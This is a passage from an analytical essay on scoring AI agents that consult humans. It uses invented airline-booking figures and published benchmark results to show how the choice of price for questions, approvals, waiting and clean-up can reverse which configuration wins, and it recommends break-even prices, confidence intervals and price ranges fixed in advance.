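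The time from request to decision combines review and waiting, which have very different prices in the example above, so the log should record when the reviewer opened the request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends tracking the age of the queue and the number of approvals per hour, and limiting each reviewer's load. A simulator can record both measures, which indicate whether one real person could have handled the requests.

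A rejection rate alone can't show whether reviewers are careful. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer rejects only 0.1 percent of requests, which is almost the same rate as a reviewer who approves everything. Measuring the share of harmful requests that reviewers catch would also take a long time using only naturally occurring cases, since it would take about 50,000 requests to collect 50 harmful ones.

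Hsu and colleagues suggest planting proposals that contain a material error and blocking them before they take effect. Fifty planted errors would estimate a catch rate of 90 percent to within about 8 percentage points. The designer should keep planted errors rare enough that reviewers don't start looking for them. The designer should also estimate the chance of harm from real logs, because planted errors don't show how often real ones occur.

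## How the same runs can support opposite verdicts

In Dong and colleagues' guessing games, the best agent changed as the price per question rose. The winner can also change at fixed prices if the experimenter changes which human costs the score includes. In the following invented data set, an agent handles 100 airline bookings in each configuration, starting from the same requests.

| | Autonomous | Gated |
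|---|---|---|
| Successful bookings | 60 | 78 |
| Clarifying questions | 0 | 250 |
| Approval requests | 0 | 400 |

With no charge for human involvement, the gated configuration is ahead by 18 points.

### Which contacts the score includes

Suppose the experimenter charges only for questions. The gated agent asks 2.5 per booking, so the break-even price is 18 ÷ 2.5 = 7.2 points per question. If approvals are charged at the same rate, the agent makes 6.5 chargeable contacts per booking and the break-even price drops to 2.8 points. At a price of 5 points, the gated agent nets 65.5 when only questions are charged and 45.5 when approvals are charged too, while the autonomous agent nets 60 in both cases.

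Leaving out approvals suits a test of how well the agent chooses its questions, but the traveller still has to deal with all 6.5 contacts.

Weighting contacts by time gives a result in between. If a question takes the traveller 1.5 minutes and an approval takes 0.25, each booking takes 4.75 minutes of the traveller's time, 3.75 for questions and 1.00 for approvals. The gated configuration then breaks even at 3.8 points per minute, or 5.7 points per question and 0.95 per approval. Approvals make up 62 percent of the contacts but only 21 percent of the time.

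A budget can completely hide the burden that questions place on users. If the rules allow an average of three questions per booking with no penalty below that limit, the gated configuration keeps its full 18-point lead. If the limit is two, these runs exceed it, and the researcher has no valid gated result until they rerun the agent under the tighter limit.

### Answering, waiting and cleaning up

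Charging in money lets the experimenter add other kinds of human cost. At $1 a minute, answering costs $4.75 per booking. The gated configuration succeeds 18 percentage points more often, so it pays only if a successful booking is worth more than about $26 ($4.75 ÷ 0.18).

Now suppose that the agent stops for 15 minutes at every contact and that delay costs $0.10 a minute. The 6.5 waits add $9.75, so a success has to be worth about $81. Approvals account for $6.00 of the $9.75, although they take the traveller only a minute in total.

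Failed bookings also take up human time. Suppose a person spends 20 minutes cleaning up each failure, for example by cancelling the wrong flight and claiming a refund, and the traveller still ends up without the right booking. The autonomous configuration fails 40 times in 100, so clean-up costs $8.00 per booking. The gated one fails 22 times in 100, so clean-up costs $4.40. If the score includes clean-up but not waiting, the gated configuration costs only $1.15 more per booking and is worth using if a success is worth more than about $6.

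The table combines these charges. The last two columns assume that a successful booking is worth $50.

| Human costs in the score | Autonomous cost | Gated cost | Gating pays if a success is worth over | Autonomous net | Gated net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0 | $30.00 | $39.00 |
| Answering | $0.00 | $4.75 | $26 | $30.00 | $34.25 |
| Answering and waiting | $0.00 | $14.50 | $81 | $30.00 | $24.50 |
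| Answering and clean-up | $8.00 | $9.15 | $6 | $22.00 | $29.85 |
| All three | $8.00 | $18.90 | $61 | $22.00 | $20.10 |

At $50 per success, the gated configuration wins in three rows and the autonomous one wins in two. An experimenter could get whichever result they wanted by choosing a row, and each row would look reasonable by itself.

### Human time that the agent never requested

Many scoring schemes penalise a system for the human time it requests but not for the time people spend checking or redoing its work. This favours the autonomous configuration, which requests no time during the task and so has a penalty of zero by definition, even if someone has to spend the next morning fixing the booking.

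The charge for fixing failures depends on how the task ends. In the table, the booking remains unsuccessful after clean-up. If the person instead spends the 20 minutes making the right booking, both configurations end with 100 successes, so they differ only in the cost of human time, which is $9.15 with gating and $8.00 without it. The autonomous configuration is therefore $1.15 cheaper, whether a booking is worth $10 or $10,000.

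A 20-minute repair greatly strengthens the case for gating if the task still fails afterward. If the task succeeds after the repair, gating is not worthwhile, because the repair would have to take longer than 4.75 ÷ 0.18 = 26.4 minutes to justify it.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this kind of threshold the "break-even defect cost". It is the time a way of working saves per task, divided by the increase in the share of results with a defect. Lijo applies it to an experiment in which consultants did a task chosen to be hard for GPT-4, a model now long out of date. Those given GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes on average and were right 60.0 percent of the time, while those without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 percent of the time. The assistance saved 11.5 minutes but added 24.5 percentage points of wrong answers, so it was worthwhile only if a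 wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to deal with later.

Someone also has to find the failures. This may mean checking all 100 autonomous bookings to find the 40 bad ones, because an agent that books the wrong cabin usually reports that it has finished. If the gated bookings need the same check, it doesn't affect the comparison, but a traveller who has just approved the itinerary may not need to check it again. If each autonomous booking needs three more minutes of checking than a gated one, the value of a success above which gating is worthwhile drops from $26 to about $10, even with no charge for repairs. With 4.75 extra minutes, both configurations use the same amount of human time, and gating is better whenever a success has any value.

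Checking time alone is also a misleading measure of the person's burden, because the person can reduce it by checking badly. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that looked for errors in short financial briefs with nine figures each. Thirty percent of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer's prompt gave the true rate, no errors got through. When the prompt put the rate at 3 percent, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

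The prompt assigned 3 minutes to a lookup and 10 hours to a missed error. By those figures, the misinformed reviewer saved about 21 minutes per brief but caused an expected loss of 135 minutes. Scoring only the time spent checking would favour this reviewer despite the larger loss. The experiment doesn't establish how much real people would cut their checking, but scoring them only on checking time would also leave out the errors they missed.

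### Review and rework in GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional tasks such as preparing spreadsheets, reports and presentations, to estimate how much time an expert would save by trying a model first. They counted the time spent both checking and redoing the model's work. On the 220 tasks they analysed, experts estimated that they needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves. Graders, timed by software, took 109 minutes to review a result.

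If the expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task when the result isn't good enough, the expected time is

**model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task**

The *win rate* is how often graders preferred the model's work to a human expert's, and it serves here as the chance that the expert accepts the result. The table shows how many times faster the work is with a model than without one. All four models are now old.

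| Model | Win rate (%) | Model time only | One try, with review and redoing | Repeated tries, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1 | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2 | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0 | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o is the fastest when the score counts only the model's time. Adding the expert's time reverses the order completely, and using GPT-4o then takes longer than doing the task by hand.

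The formula also gives the lowest win rate at which a model saves time. Trying the model adds its running time and the review, and it avoids the 404 minutes of work only when the result is good enough. The win rate therefore has to exceed

**(model time + review time) ÷ time to do the task**

For a very fast model, the threshold is about 109 ÷ 404, or 27 percent. GPT-4o is far below it, and o4-mini is just above it. Trying again doesn't help a model below the threshold, because every new attempt needs another 109-minute review. GPT-4o therefore does worse with repeated tries than with one.

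The saving depends heavily on how much rework is assumed. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the expert starts again from scratch whenever the model's work fails to win. Lijo recalculates the figure for GPT-5, assuming that repairs take less effort and that the expert accepts more of the model's work, and gets values from 1.12 to 3.56. The highest value applies when nothing needs fixing, and even then the expert spends 109 minutes reviewing the work.

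Graders' ratings of GPT-5's losing results suggest that it is too pessimistic to assume the expert starts again every time. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only the work with those two ratings, they would redo at most 18 percent of tasks and work at least 2.2 times as fast as without the model.

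Patwardhan and colleagues still account for the model's work and the human's differently. They charge for reviewing the model's work but not the human's, although a supervisor would often review that too. They also assume that the human's work is always acceptable. Both choices count against the model. They leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which favours the model, and acknowledge that this cost could be disproportionately high in some fields.

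GDPval compares an expert who uses a model with one who doesn't, but the same accounting works for gated and autonomous configurations. For each of them, when the person redoes every failed task, the human time is

**answering + checking + (1 − success rate) × redoing**

The experimenter could estimate the last two terms by having a few people check and repair a sample of results from each configuration. The simulated human would still handle the questions and approvals during the runs.

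Timing the whole job is another way to avoid penalizing only one side of the comparison. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had five people reproduce results from 20 scientific papers, sometimes by hand and sometimes with a coding agent. Across 50 sessions, working by hand took 2.11 times as long as working with the agent. The true gap is probably larger, because five of the 25 manual sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with the agent did.

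This measure includes the time spent starting the agent, redirecting it and recovering from its errors, whether or not it asked for help. But it counts the length of the session rather than the person's active work. The agent needed no help after setup in 19 of its 25 sessions, so the person may have been free for much of those sessions. The study also had no verified correct results, so the measure can't account for errors that people discovered later.

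### HiL-Bench and a zero for never asking

Some metrics favour one configuration by design. Trinh and colleagues built HiL-Bench, a benchmark of tasks with hidden details, so that an agent would need to ask questions to pass. They kept a task only if reference models without access to the simulated human passed it at most 5 percent of the time, and they rejected any missing detail that an agent could guess or look up. An autonomous configuration therefore scores close to zero.

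Like the filter in HAS-Bench, this is useful for testing collaboration but makes the benchmark a poor guide to ordinary work, where many requests are complete or leave out only details an agent can guess.

HiL-Bench also has a separate score for the questions, Ask-F1. It combines *precision*, the share of questions that target a hidden detail, with *recall*, the share of hidden details that the agent asks about:

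**Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

An agent that never asks has a recall of zero and an undefined precision (0 ÷ 0), so its Ask-F1 is zero by convention. In the invented booking data, the autonomous configuration would get an Ask-F1 of zero despite its 60 successful bookings.

Trinh and colleagues chose this formula to also penalize excessive questions. In their example, a task has five hidden details and an agent asks 50 questions. Four of the questions are relevant, and each uncovers a different detail. The agent's recall is 4 ÷ 5, or 80 percent, and its precision is 4 ÷ 50, or 8 percent. Its Ask-F1 is therefore 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5 percent.

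If each relevant question uncovers a different detail, the formula simplifies to

**Ask-F1 = 2 × details found ÷ (questions asked + details hidden)**

In the example, that is 8 ÷ 55. In this version, the penalty for a useless question shrinks as the agent asks more questions. An agent that found four of the five details with four questions would score 8 ÷ 9, or 88.9 percent, and one useless question would lower its score to 80.0 percent. The agent that asked 50 questions would lose only 0.3 percentage points by asking a useless 51st. A real person would probably find the 51st question at least as annoying as the fifth.

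Under the simplified formula, another question raises the expected score if its chance of uncovering a new detail is more than half the current Ask-F1. The agent at 14.5 percent should therefore ask any question with more than a 7.3 percent chance of uncovering one, while the agent at 88.9 percent should require more than 44 percent. These thresholds don't depend on how important the detail is or how long the person needs to answer.

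Ask-F1 also does not measure whether the agent finished the task. The table shows results on software tasks, where an agent passes if it succeeds at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Tasks passed (%) | Ask-F1 (%) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.4 | 29.9 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3 | 41.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.0 | 33.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3 | 35.6 | 1.8 |

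Claude Opus 4.6 passed the most tasks but had the lowest Ask-F1. It asked many questions that missed the hidden details.

A net score would lead to the same verdict as the pass rate here. If an agent that never asks passes nothing, Claude has the best net score of the four models as long as the penalty per question is below 2.0 points, and above that, never asking scores better than any of them. So no penalty per question would make the order by net score match the order by Ask-F1.

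Claude leads Gemini by only about six of the 150 software tasks, so the ranking of these two models is uncertain. The break-even price would also be about a third as high if the question counts are for a single attempt, because a pass can take three attempts.

The low pass rates are already out of date. Trinh and colleagues list Muse Wonder 1.0 first on the benchmark's December 2026 leaderboard, with a score of 79.7, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. Better agents won't remove the difference between the metrics, because one measures the result and the other measures the questions.

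Ask-F1 also gives no usable score when a request has no hidden details, however many needless questions the agent asks, because recall is then 0 ÷ 0. HiL-Bench has no such tasks, but a study of everyday bookings would have many.

### Success per second of human effort

Dividing success by human effort can favour a system that fails most of the time, even though it seems to avoid having to choose a price. A study of household robots shows this. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) had 18 people work with a robot that could ask for help with steps it couldn't do. Each person worked with the paper's system, MICoBot, and with a simpler baseline in which a language model divided up the steps.

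| | Baseline | MICoBot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (%) | 27.8 | 77.8 |
| Human effort per task (seconds) | 23.3 | 94.3 |
| Percentage points of success per second | 1.19 | 0.83 |

The baseline has the better ratio even though it failed almost three-quarters of the time. Most people with a parcel to open or a gift to wrap would presumably spend another 71 seconds to raise the chance of success by 50 percentage points.

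Dividing MICoBot's 50 extra points of success by the 71 extra seconds of effort gives the break-even rate between the two systems, 0.70 points per second. At $1 a minute, those 71 seconds cost $1.18, so MICoBot is the better choice if completing the task is worth more than about $2.37.

The ratio's verdict also depends on how the experimenter averages it, because the tasks were very different.

| Task | Success, baseline / MICoBot (%) | Human seconds, baseline / MICoBot | Success per second, baseline / MICoBot |
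|---|---|---|---|
| Open a package and pour it into a bowl | 83 / 100 | 36.7 / 48.0 | 2.3 / 2.1 |
| Assemble a toy car | 0 / 67 | 20.8 / 197.3 | 0 / 0.3 |
| Pack a gift box | 0 / 67 | 12.5 / 37.5 | 0 / 1.8 |

Yu and colleagues point out that the baseline leads because of the first task. On the other two, it used people's time and completed nothing. The published ratios are average success divided by average effort. Averaging the three tasks' ratios instead gives 0.77 for the baseline and 1.40 for MICoBot, which reverses the ranking.

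Lijo constructs a similar reversal for time savings. A tool that slows short tasks and speeds up long ones can raise the average ratio of assisted to unassisted time by 21 percent while cutting the total time by 10 percent. The total is the better basis for a net score because a person who saves an hour on one task can spend it on several short ones.

Averaging differently still wouldn't remove the incentive to avoid hard work. If the baseline had immediately refused the toy car and the gift box, its success rate would have stayed the same and its average effort would have dropped to about 12 seconds. Its overall ratio would have almost doubled, to about 2.3, even though the baseline would have been no more useful.

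The effort figures also leave out the time people spend after a failure. If the person finishes every failed task, taking r seconds on average, the baseline uses 23.3 + 0.722r seconds of human time and MICoBot uses 94.3 + 0.222r. The two are equal when r is 142 seconds. Above that, MICoBot saves human time overall, even though it uses four times as much during the task. Some repairs could easily take that long, since people spent an average of 197 seconds on the toy car even with MICoBot's help.

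For the airline bookings, the gated configuration's ratio is 78 ÷ 4.75, or 16.4 points per minute of answering. The autonomous configuration has no answering time, so its ratio is undefined. An agent that needed one second of help and succeeded 60 percent of the time would score 3,600 points per minute, so in practice the ratio always favours the configuration that involves the person least. Ask-F1 has the opposite bias, because it gives that configuration a score of zero.

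The same problem can arise when a study compares two ways of setting up one agent. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex on HiL-Bench tasks. With its default instructions, Codex asked 0.5 questions on average and passed 7.3 percent of tasks. When told that it would fail unless it asked, and that it must not infer answers from the code, it asked 4.7 questions on average and passed 53.3 percent.

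The stricter instructions raised the success rate from 7 percent to 53 percent and added 4.2 questions. Success per question fell from 14.6 points to 11.3, so the less strict instructions score better on that ratio. The stricter ones are the better choice if each extra question is counted as a loss of less than about 11 points.

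## Testing whether the price decides the verdict

If a study publishes the components of its net score, readers can often check how far a result depends on the price without any new runs. The components are the task reward, the number of questions, the number of approvals, and the minutes of human time spent answering, waiting and cleaning up, each reported separately for every configuration. Results for each task are even more useful, because averages alone don't show how uncertain a comparison is.

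Suppose the invented airline example now has 200 bookings in each configuration, with the same averages as before. The autonomous configuration succeeds on 60 percent of bookings. The gated one succeeds on 78 percent and asks 2.5 questions per booking.

### The break-even price and its interval

The break-even price is the difference in task reward divided by the difference in human cost, here 18 ÷ 2.5 = 7.2 points per question. If one configuration earns more reward at a lower human cost, it scores higher at every price, so there is no break-even price.

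The 18-point gain has a standard error of √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200 + 0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 200) = 0.045, or 4.5 points, which gives a 95 percent interval of 9.1 to 26.9 points. Dividing both ends by 2.5 questions gives a break-even price between about 3.6 and 10.8 points, a threefold range even with 400 runs.

Both configurations attempt the same bookings, so matching the runs booking by booking can narrow this interval. Suppose the gated configuration succeeds on 44 bookings that the autonomous one gets wrong, and fails on 8 that the autonomous one gets right. The standard error then drops to 3.4 points, and the interval for the break-even price narrows to between 4.6 and 9.8.

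These intervals treat the number of questions as exact. Fieller's method, a standard way to put an interval around a ratio, allows for error in both parts. It keeps every price λ for which

**|difference in reward − λ × difference in cost| ≤ 1.96 × its standard error**

The interval contains the prices at which the data don't show which net score is higher. If the number of questions per booking has a standard deviation of 2 and is unrelated to success, the unmatched interval widens only from 3.6–10.8 to 3.6–11.0.

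The correction matters more when two gated systems ask almost equally often. *AskWise* (2026), a study of systems that turn questions into database queries, compares one policy that picks a clarifying question immediately with another that first runs more queries to confirm which question is best. Both answer every case correctly. The second runs 0.61875 more queries per case and asks 0.025 fewer questions, so if each question counts as c queries, the second policy uses 0.61875 − 0.025c more queries per case in total. This formula is helpful because readers can use it to find the break-even price, which is about 25 queries per question. But that price depends on dividing by the difference in questions asked, which is only 48 over 1,920 cases, so a small change in that difference would change the break-even price substantially.

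The interval for a ratio may have no upper limit when the denominator could be zero. Zhang and colleagues had this problem when estimating how much of the gain from asking remains under a cap, because the gain itself was uncertain in the airline domain. They had been discarding resamples in which asking brought no gain, and switched to Fieller's method after seeing the airline results. The switch was right, because discarding those resamples can make the ratio look more certain than it is.

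For break-even prices, they resampled the tasks 10,000 times, keeping each task's results together. The table shows their prices converted to points of reward per unit of human cost.

| Comparison | Reward lost (points) | Break-even price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of one against no limit | 7.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 to 2.7 |
| Cap of two against no limit | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Cap of three against no limit | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 to 2.4 |
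| "Ask sparingly" prompt against no limit | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.1 to 4.9 |
| Question review against a plain cap | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 to 5.3 |

Someone who would give up more than about 2 points of reward to avoid one unit of cost should prefer a cap of three questions to unlimited questions. At a price of 3 points, all three caps are clearly better than no limit, because 3 is above the whole interval for each cap. The intervals for the prompt and the question review both contain 3, so it is unclear from the data whether either is worth using at that price.

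### Net score across the price range

To interpret a break-even price, the designer needs to know which prices are plausible. If a question takes 1.5 minutes and the traveller's time is worth $1 a minute, the question costs $1.50. If a successful booking is worth between $20 and $100, that cost is equivalent to a drop in the success rate of 7.5 percentage points at $20 and 1.5 points at $100.

Over that range, the gated configuration's net score falls in a straight line from 74.3 to 59.3, while the autonomous one stays at 60. The lines cross at a price of 7.2 points, so gating scores higher at almost every price in the range. That advantage is less certain once the margin of error is included. If the experimenter resampled the bookings many times, the gated configuration would score higher in about 99 percent of resamples at a price of 3 points, 89 percent at 5 points and 43 percent at 7.5.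 Health economists plot this share against the price when they compare treatments, and call the plot a cost-effectiveness acceptability curve. It suits these experiments because it shows the crossing point and the uncertainty in one line.

With more than two configurations, the winner can change several times as the price changes. The following net scores come from the average rewards and costs that Zhang and colleagues report for eight models.

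| Price per unit | No optional questions | Cap of one | Cap of two | Cap of three | No limit | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.4 | 42.3 | 45.4 | 46.6 | 49.4 | No limit |
| 1 | 35.4 | 41.1 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 45.0 | No limit |
| 2 | 35.4 | 39.9 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 | Cap of two |
| 3 | 35.4 | 38.7 | 39.0 | 38.1 | 36.1 | Cap of two |
| 5 | 35.4 | 36.3 | 34.8 | 32.4 | 27.3 | Cap of one |
| 10 | 35.4 | 30.4 | 24.1 | 18.2 | 5.2 | No optional questions |

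As the price rises, the best choice changes from no limit to a cap of two at a little under 2 points, to a cap of one at about 3.3, and to no optional questions at about 5.8. A cap of three beats unlimited asking at any price above 1.8, but it is hardly ever the best choice. So a break-even price between two configurations doesn't show that either is the best choice.

The last row also shows why a sweep should always include the configuration with no contacts. Zhang and colleagues considered only the three caps and unlimited asking when they listed the best setting at each price. A cap of one was the best of these at a price of 10 points, but asking no optional questions scores 5 points higher at that price.

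A paper that tests several prices should report the net score at each one, not only the average. Each net score is a straight-line function of price, so its average over several prices equals the score at the average price. In one test, Zhang and colleagues averaged over seven prices from 1 to 100 points per unit. This is equivalent to using a single price of about 27 points, which is that high mostly because of the two largest prices. For GPT-6-Astra on 60 tasks, a cap of one beats unlimited asking by 31 points at that price, but unlimited asking wins by 14 points at a price of 3, which they use elsewhere.

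A fair sweep also lets each method use its best settings at every price. Otherwise, a method tuned for a low price would look worse than it needs to at a high one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tuned both their agent's word allowances and the competing methods' settings at each price. But picking the best of many noisy scores favours whichever method has the most settings to pick from, as in the sweep by Dong and colleagues. Choosing the settings on one set of tasks and scoring them on another avoids this bias.

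### Different break-even prices for different models

One model's break-even price may be of little use for another. The table gives the price at which unlimited asking ties with asking no optional questions, which Zhang and colleagues measured over four customer-service domains.

| Model | Reward without optional questions | Reward with no limit | Break-even price (points per unit) |
|---|---|---|---|
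| GPT-6-Astra | 51.5 | 74.4 | 7.8 |
| Grok-4.6 | 36.3 | 66.0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.4 | 46.1 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.5 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.0 | 29.1 | 2.2 |
| Grok-4.3 | 42.4 | 57.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0 | 48.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 17.7 | 20.2 | 0.8 |

At a price of 5 points, unlimited asking pays for two models and not for the other six. Ability at the task doesn't predict which. Grok-4.3 has the second-highest reward without optional questions but comes sixth by break-even price. (Llama-4-Maverick's gain is small enough that it may be zero.)

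The contrast is greatest on the telecom tasks. GPT-6-Astra asks 1.6 optional questions per session and gains 31.9 points, or about 20 per question. GPT-4.1 asks 5.7 and gains 5.5 points, or about 1 per question. At any price between those two values, asking is worthwhile for GPT-6-Astra but not for GPT-4.1. An experimenter who tested only GPT-4.1 might conclude that models shouldn't ask telecom customers optional questions, when the problem is GPT-4.1's choice of questions.

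These figures average over all the questions a model asks, and the last few are usually worth less than the first. Averaged over the eight models, unlimited asking breaks even with asking no optional questions at a price of 3.2 points per unit, but the questions after the third add only 1.8 points per unit. At a price of 2.5, unlimited asking therefore scores higher than asking no optional questions but lower than a cap of three. A study with only one gated configuration would not show this.

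### Changing the count, the effort and the wait

The next check is to repeat the calculation under other reasonable rules for counting and charging, changing the price whenever the unit changes. In the airline example, the drop from 7.2 points per question to 2.8 points per contact overstates the change, because most of the contacts are quick approvals, which deserve a lower price. In money, the change is modest. Gating pays when a success is worth more than $21 if only questions are charged for, or more than $26 if approvals are charged for too.

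Varying one assumption at a time can miss a reversal of the verdict. If a success is worth $50, the 18-point gain is worth $9.00 per booking. The table gives the gated configuration's advantage per booking at that value, using the earlier figures of 4.75 minutes of answering, 6.5 contacts and $0.10 per minute of delay.

| Charge for the traveller's time | No wait | 5 minutes per contact | 10 minutes per contact |
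|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 a minute | $6.63 | $3.38 | $0.13 |
| $1.00 a minute | $4.25 | $1.00 | −$2.25 |
| $1.50 a minute | $1.88 | −$1.38 | −$4.63 |

At $1.00 a minute with no wait, gating is ahead. It stays ahead if the charge rises to $1.50 or if a five-minute wait is added, but the autonomous configuration is ahead if both changes are made. Researchers who reported only the two separate checks would call the result robust, even though two changes that aren't extreme reverse it when combined.

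There are too many pairs of assumptions to print them all, so it makes sense to start with the two that change the net score most over their plausible ranges. In this example, those are the waiting time and the value of a success.

### Rescoring and rerunning

Every calculation so far *rescores* recorded runs by applying a new price to the recorded behaviour. *Rerunning* gives the system the new price and lets it behave differently. Rescoring takes almost no computation and is exact for an agent that doesn't know the price. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested knew their cap but not the price, so rescoring the runs at each cap was the right method.

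Rescoring can underrate a system that reacts to the price. Suppose the gated airline agent asked its 2.5 questions when the price was 2 points. Rescored at 8 points, it nets 78 − 20 = 58 and loses to the autonomous configuration's 60. If the agent had been run with the 8-point price, it might have asked only the most useful question and succeeded on 72 percent of bookings. It would then have netted 72 − 8 = 64 and beaten the autonomous configuration.

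The same holds for any system that chooses well. It could still behave as before at the new price, so it would change only if another behaviour scored better. Rescoring therefore gives the lowest net score such a system could get.

In the procurement model of Wang and colleagues, with their example values and a submission fee of 8, the formulas give an expected total cost of about 10.5 for an agent that still asks at once and about 7.7 for one that adapts by searching first. A rival with a cost of 9 would therefore beat the agent if its existing runs were rescored with this fee, but lose if the agent were rerun.

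But real systems don't always react sensibly to the price. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an assistant whose prompt states one price per clarifying question and another per word of the final answer. The assistant can give its best guess, cover several interpretations in a longer answer, or ask a question. They generated many conversations with a simulated user at different prices, then fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 2 9B, on the ones with the best net scores.

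The table compares the trained model with two larger models that received the prices and instructions but no training. All were tested on trivia questions, with accuracy scored from 0 to 100. No system could ask more than one question, so the share of conversations with a question is also the average number of questions per conversation. The last two columns multiply that share by the price of 20.

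| System | Asks at price 0 (%) | Asks at price 2 (%) | Asks at price 20 (%) | Charge at 20, rescored from price 0 | Charge at 20, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 54.8 | 42.7 | 18.3 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.9 | 29.8 | 22.4 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6 | 34.2 | 49.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 |

Rescoring would charge the trained assistant three times as much as it incurs when it knows the price. It would undercharge Gemini 2.5 Flash, which asks more as questions become more expensive. All three models are old, and newer ones may handle a stated price better, but an experimenter should test this before treating a rescored result as a lower limit.

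The trained assistant also adjusted smoothly to prices not used in training, but its choices were still far from perfect. When the price rose from 0 to 20, it made 45 percent of the changes in strategy that would have raised its score on the trivia questions, and only 49 percent of the changes it made were correct. A rerun measures how well a particular system uses the price, and that system's response may fall well short of the best possible one.

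A practical compromise is to rescore over the whole range of prices, then rerun at both ends of the range and near the break-even price. If the system asks equally often at all three prices, rescoring is probably good enough. If the developer would retrain the system for a different price, the rerun has to include that training.

### Fixing the price range in advance

An experimenter who has seen the results can nearly always find a reasonable-sounding price that favours their preferred configuration. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their net scores with a price of 0.03, or 3 points, per unit, and state that they chose it after the evaluation. All three caps beat unlimited asking at that price, but unlimited asking beats all three at 1 point per unit. Both prices lie outside the intervals for the break-even prices.

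The choice of 3 points is less worrying than it sounds, because they also published the break-even prices, which don't depend on it. It is also close to 3.2, the break-even price for their question-reviewing method against a plain cap, so the net scores of those two come out equal. A higher price would have made their method look better. A reader couldn't have checked any of this from a single net score.

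It is safer to write down the price range before the first scored run, along with the reason for it, such as measured answering times and a wage. The same note should include the unit of human cost, the configurations and the main comparison. Pilot runs can inform these choices if they use different tasks from the final test.

The designer can also choose the decision rule in advance. The gated configuration wins if the whole price range lies below the interval for the break-even price, and the autonomous one wins if the whole range lies above it. In any other case, either the verdict depends on the price or the study is too small to reach one.

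With an interval of 3.6 to 10.8 points per question, gating would win across a range of 0.5 to 3. In the airline example's range of 1.5 to 7.5, gating wins up to 3.6 points, and the result is inconclusive above that. To establish that gating still wins at 5 points, the study would need about 520 bookings per configuration instead of 200, assuming the success rates stayed the same and the analysis didn't match the bookings.

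### Errors that a price sweep can't correct

Some assumptions, such as how much information the simulated human volunteers, affect the runs themselves, so changing the price afterward doesn't reveal them. When Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6-Astra with two sets of instructions for the simulated user, they also tested question review under the cap of one.

| Simulated user's instructions | Reward, plain cap | Reward, with question review | Human cost, plain cap / review |
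|---|---|---|---|
| Give details only when asked | 58.3 | 70.0 | 1.24 / 1.11 |
| Benchmarks' original instructions | 85.8 | 83.3 | 1.03 / 1.00 |

With the first set of instructions, question review adds 11.7 points and lowers the human cost, so it wins at every price. With the original instructions, it loses 2.5 points and saves only 0.03 units, so it would come out ahead only above roughly 86 points per unit. Sweeping the price from 0 to 20 points per unit would therefore not change the winner under either set, even though the two sets have different winners. The sample is small, and GPT-4.1 with a cap of one gained from review under both sets, so the reversal may not be common. Zhang and colleagues point out that neither simulated user is known to be more realistic, and recommend testing agents with both.

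The instructions also change the break-even prices. For GPT-6-Astra, a cap of one ties with unlimited asking at a price of 10.6 points per unit when the user gives details only on request, and at 3.8 points under the original instructions. At a price of 5, the designer would set no limit if the user gives details only on request, but would choose the cap under the original instructions.

An unrepresentative set of tasks is harder to detect, because every run in the study shares the problem. Suppose all 200 airline requests leave something out, but only a third of real requests do. If the agent recognises complete requests and asks nothing about them, its average gain and number of questions both fall to a third, so the break-even price stays at 7.2 points. If it asks one needless question about each complete request, it averages a gain of 6 points and 1.5 questions per request, and the break-even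 price drops to 4.0. Recalculating the results from the original 200 bookings can't reveal that drop, because none of them was a complete request. The experimenter has to add complete requests in roughly the proportion real users send them and run both configurations again.
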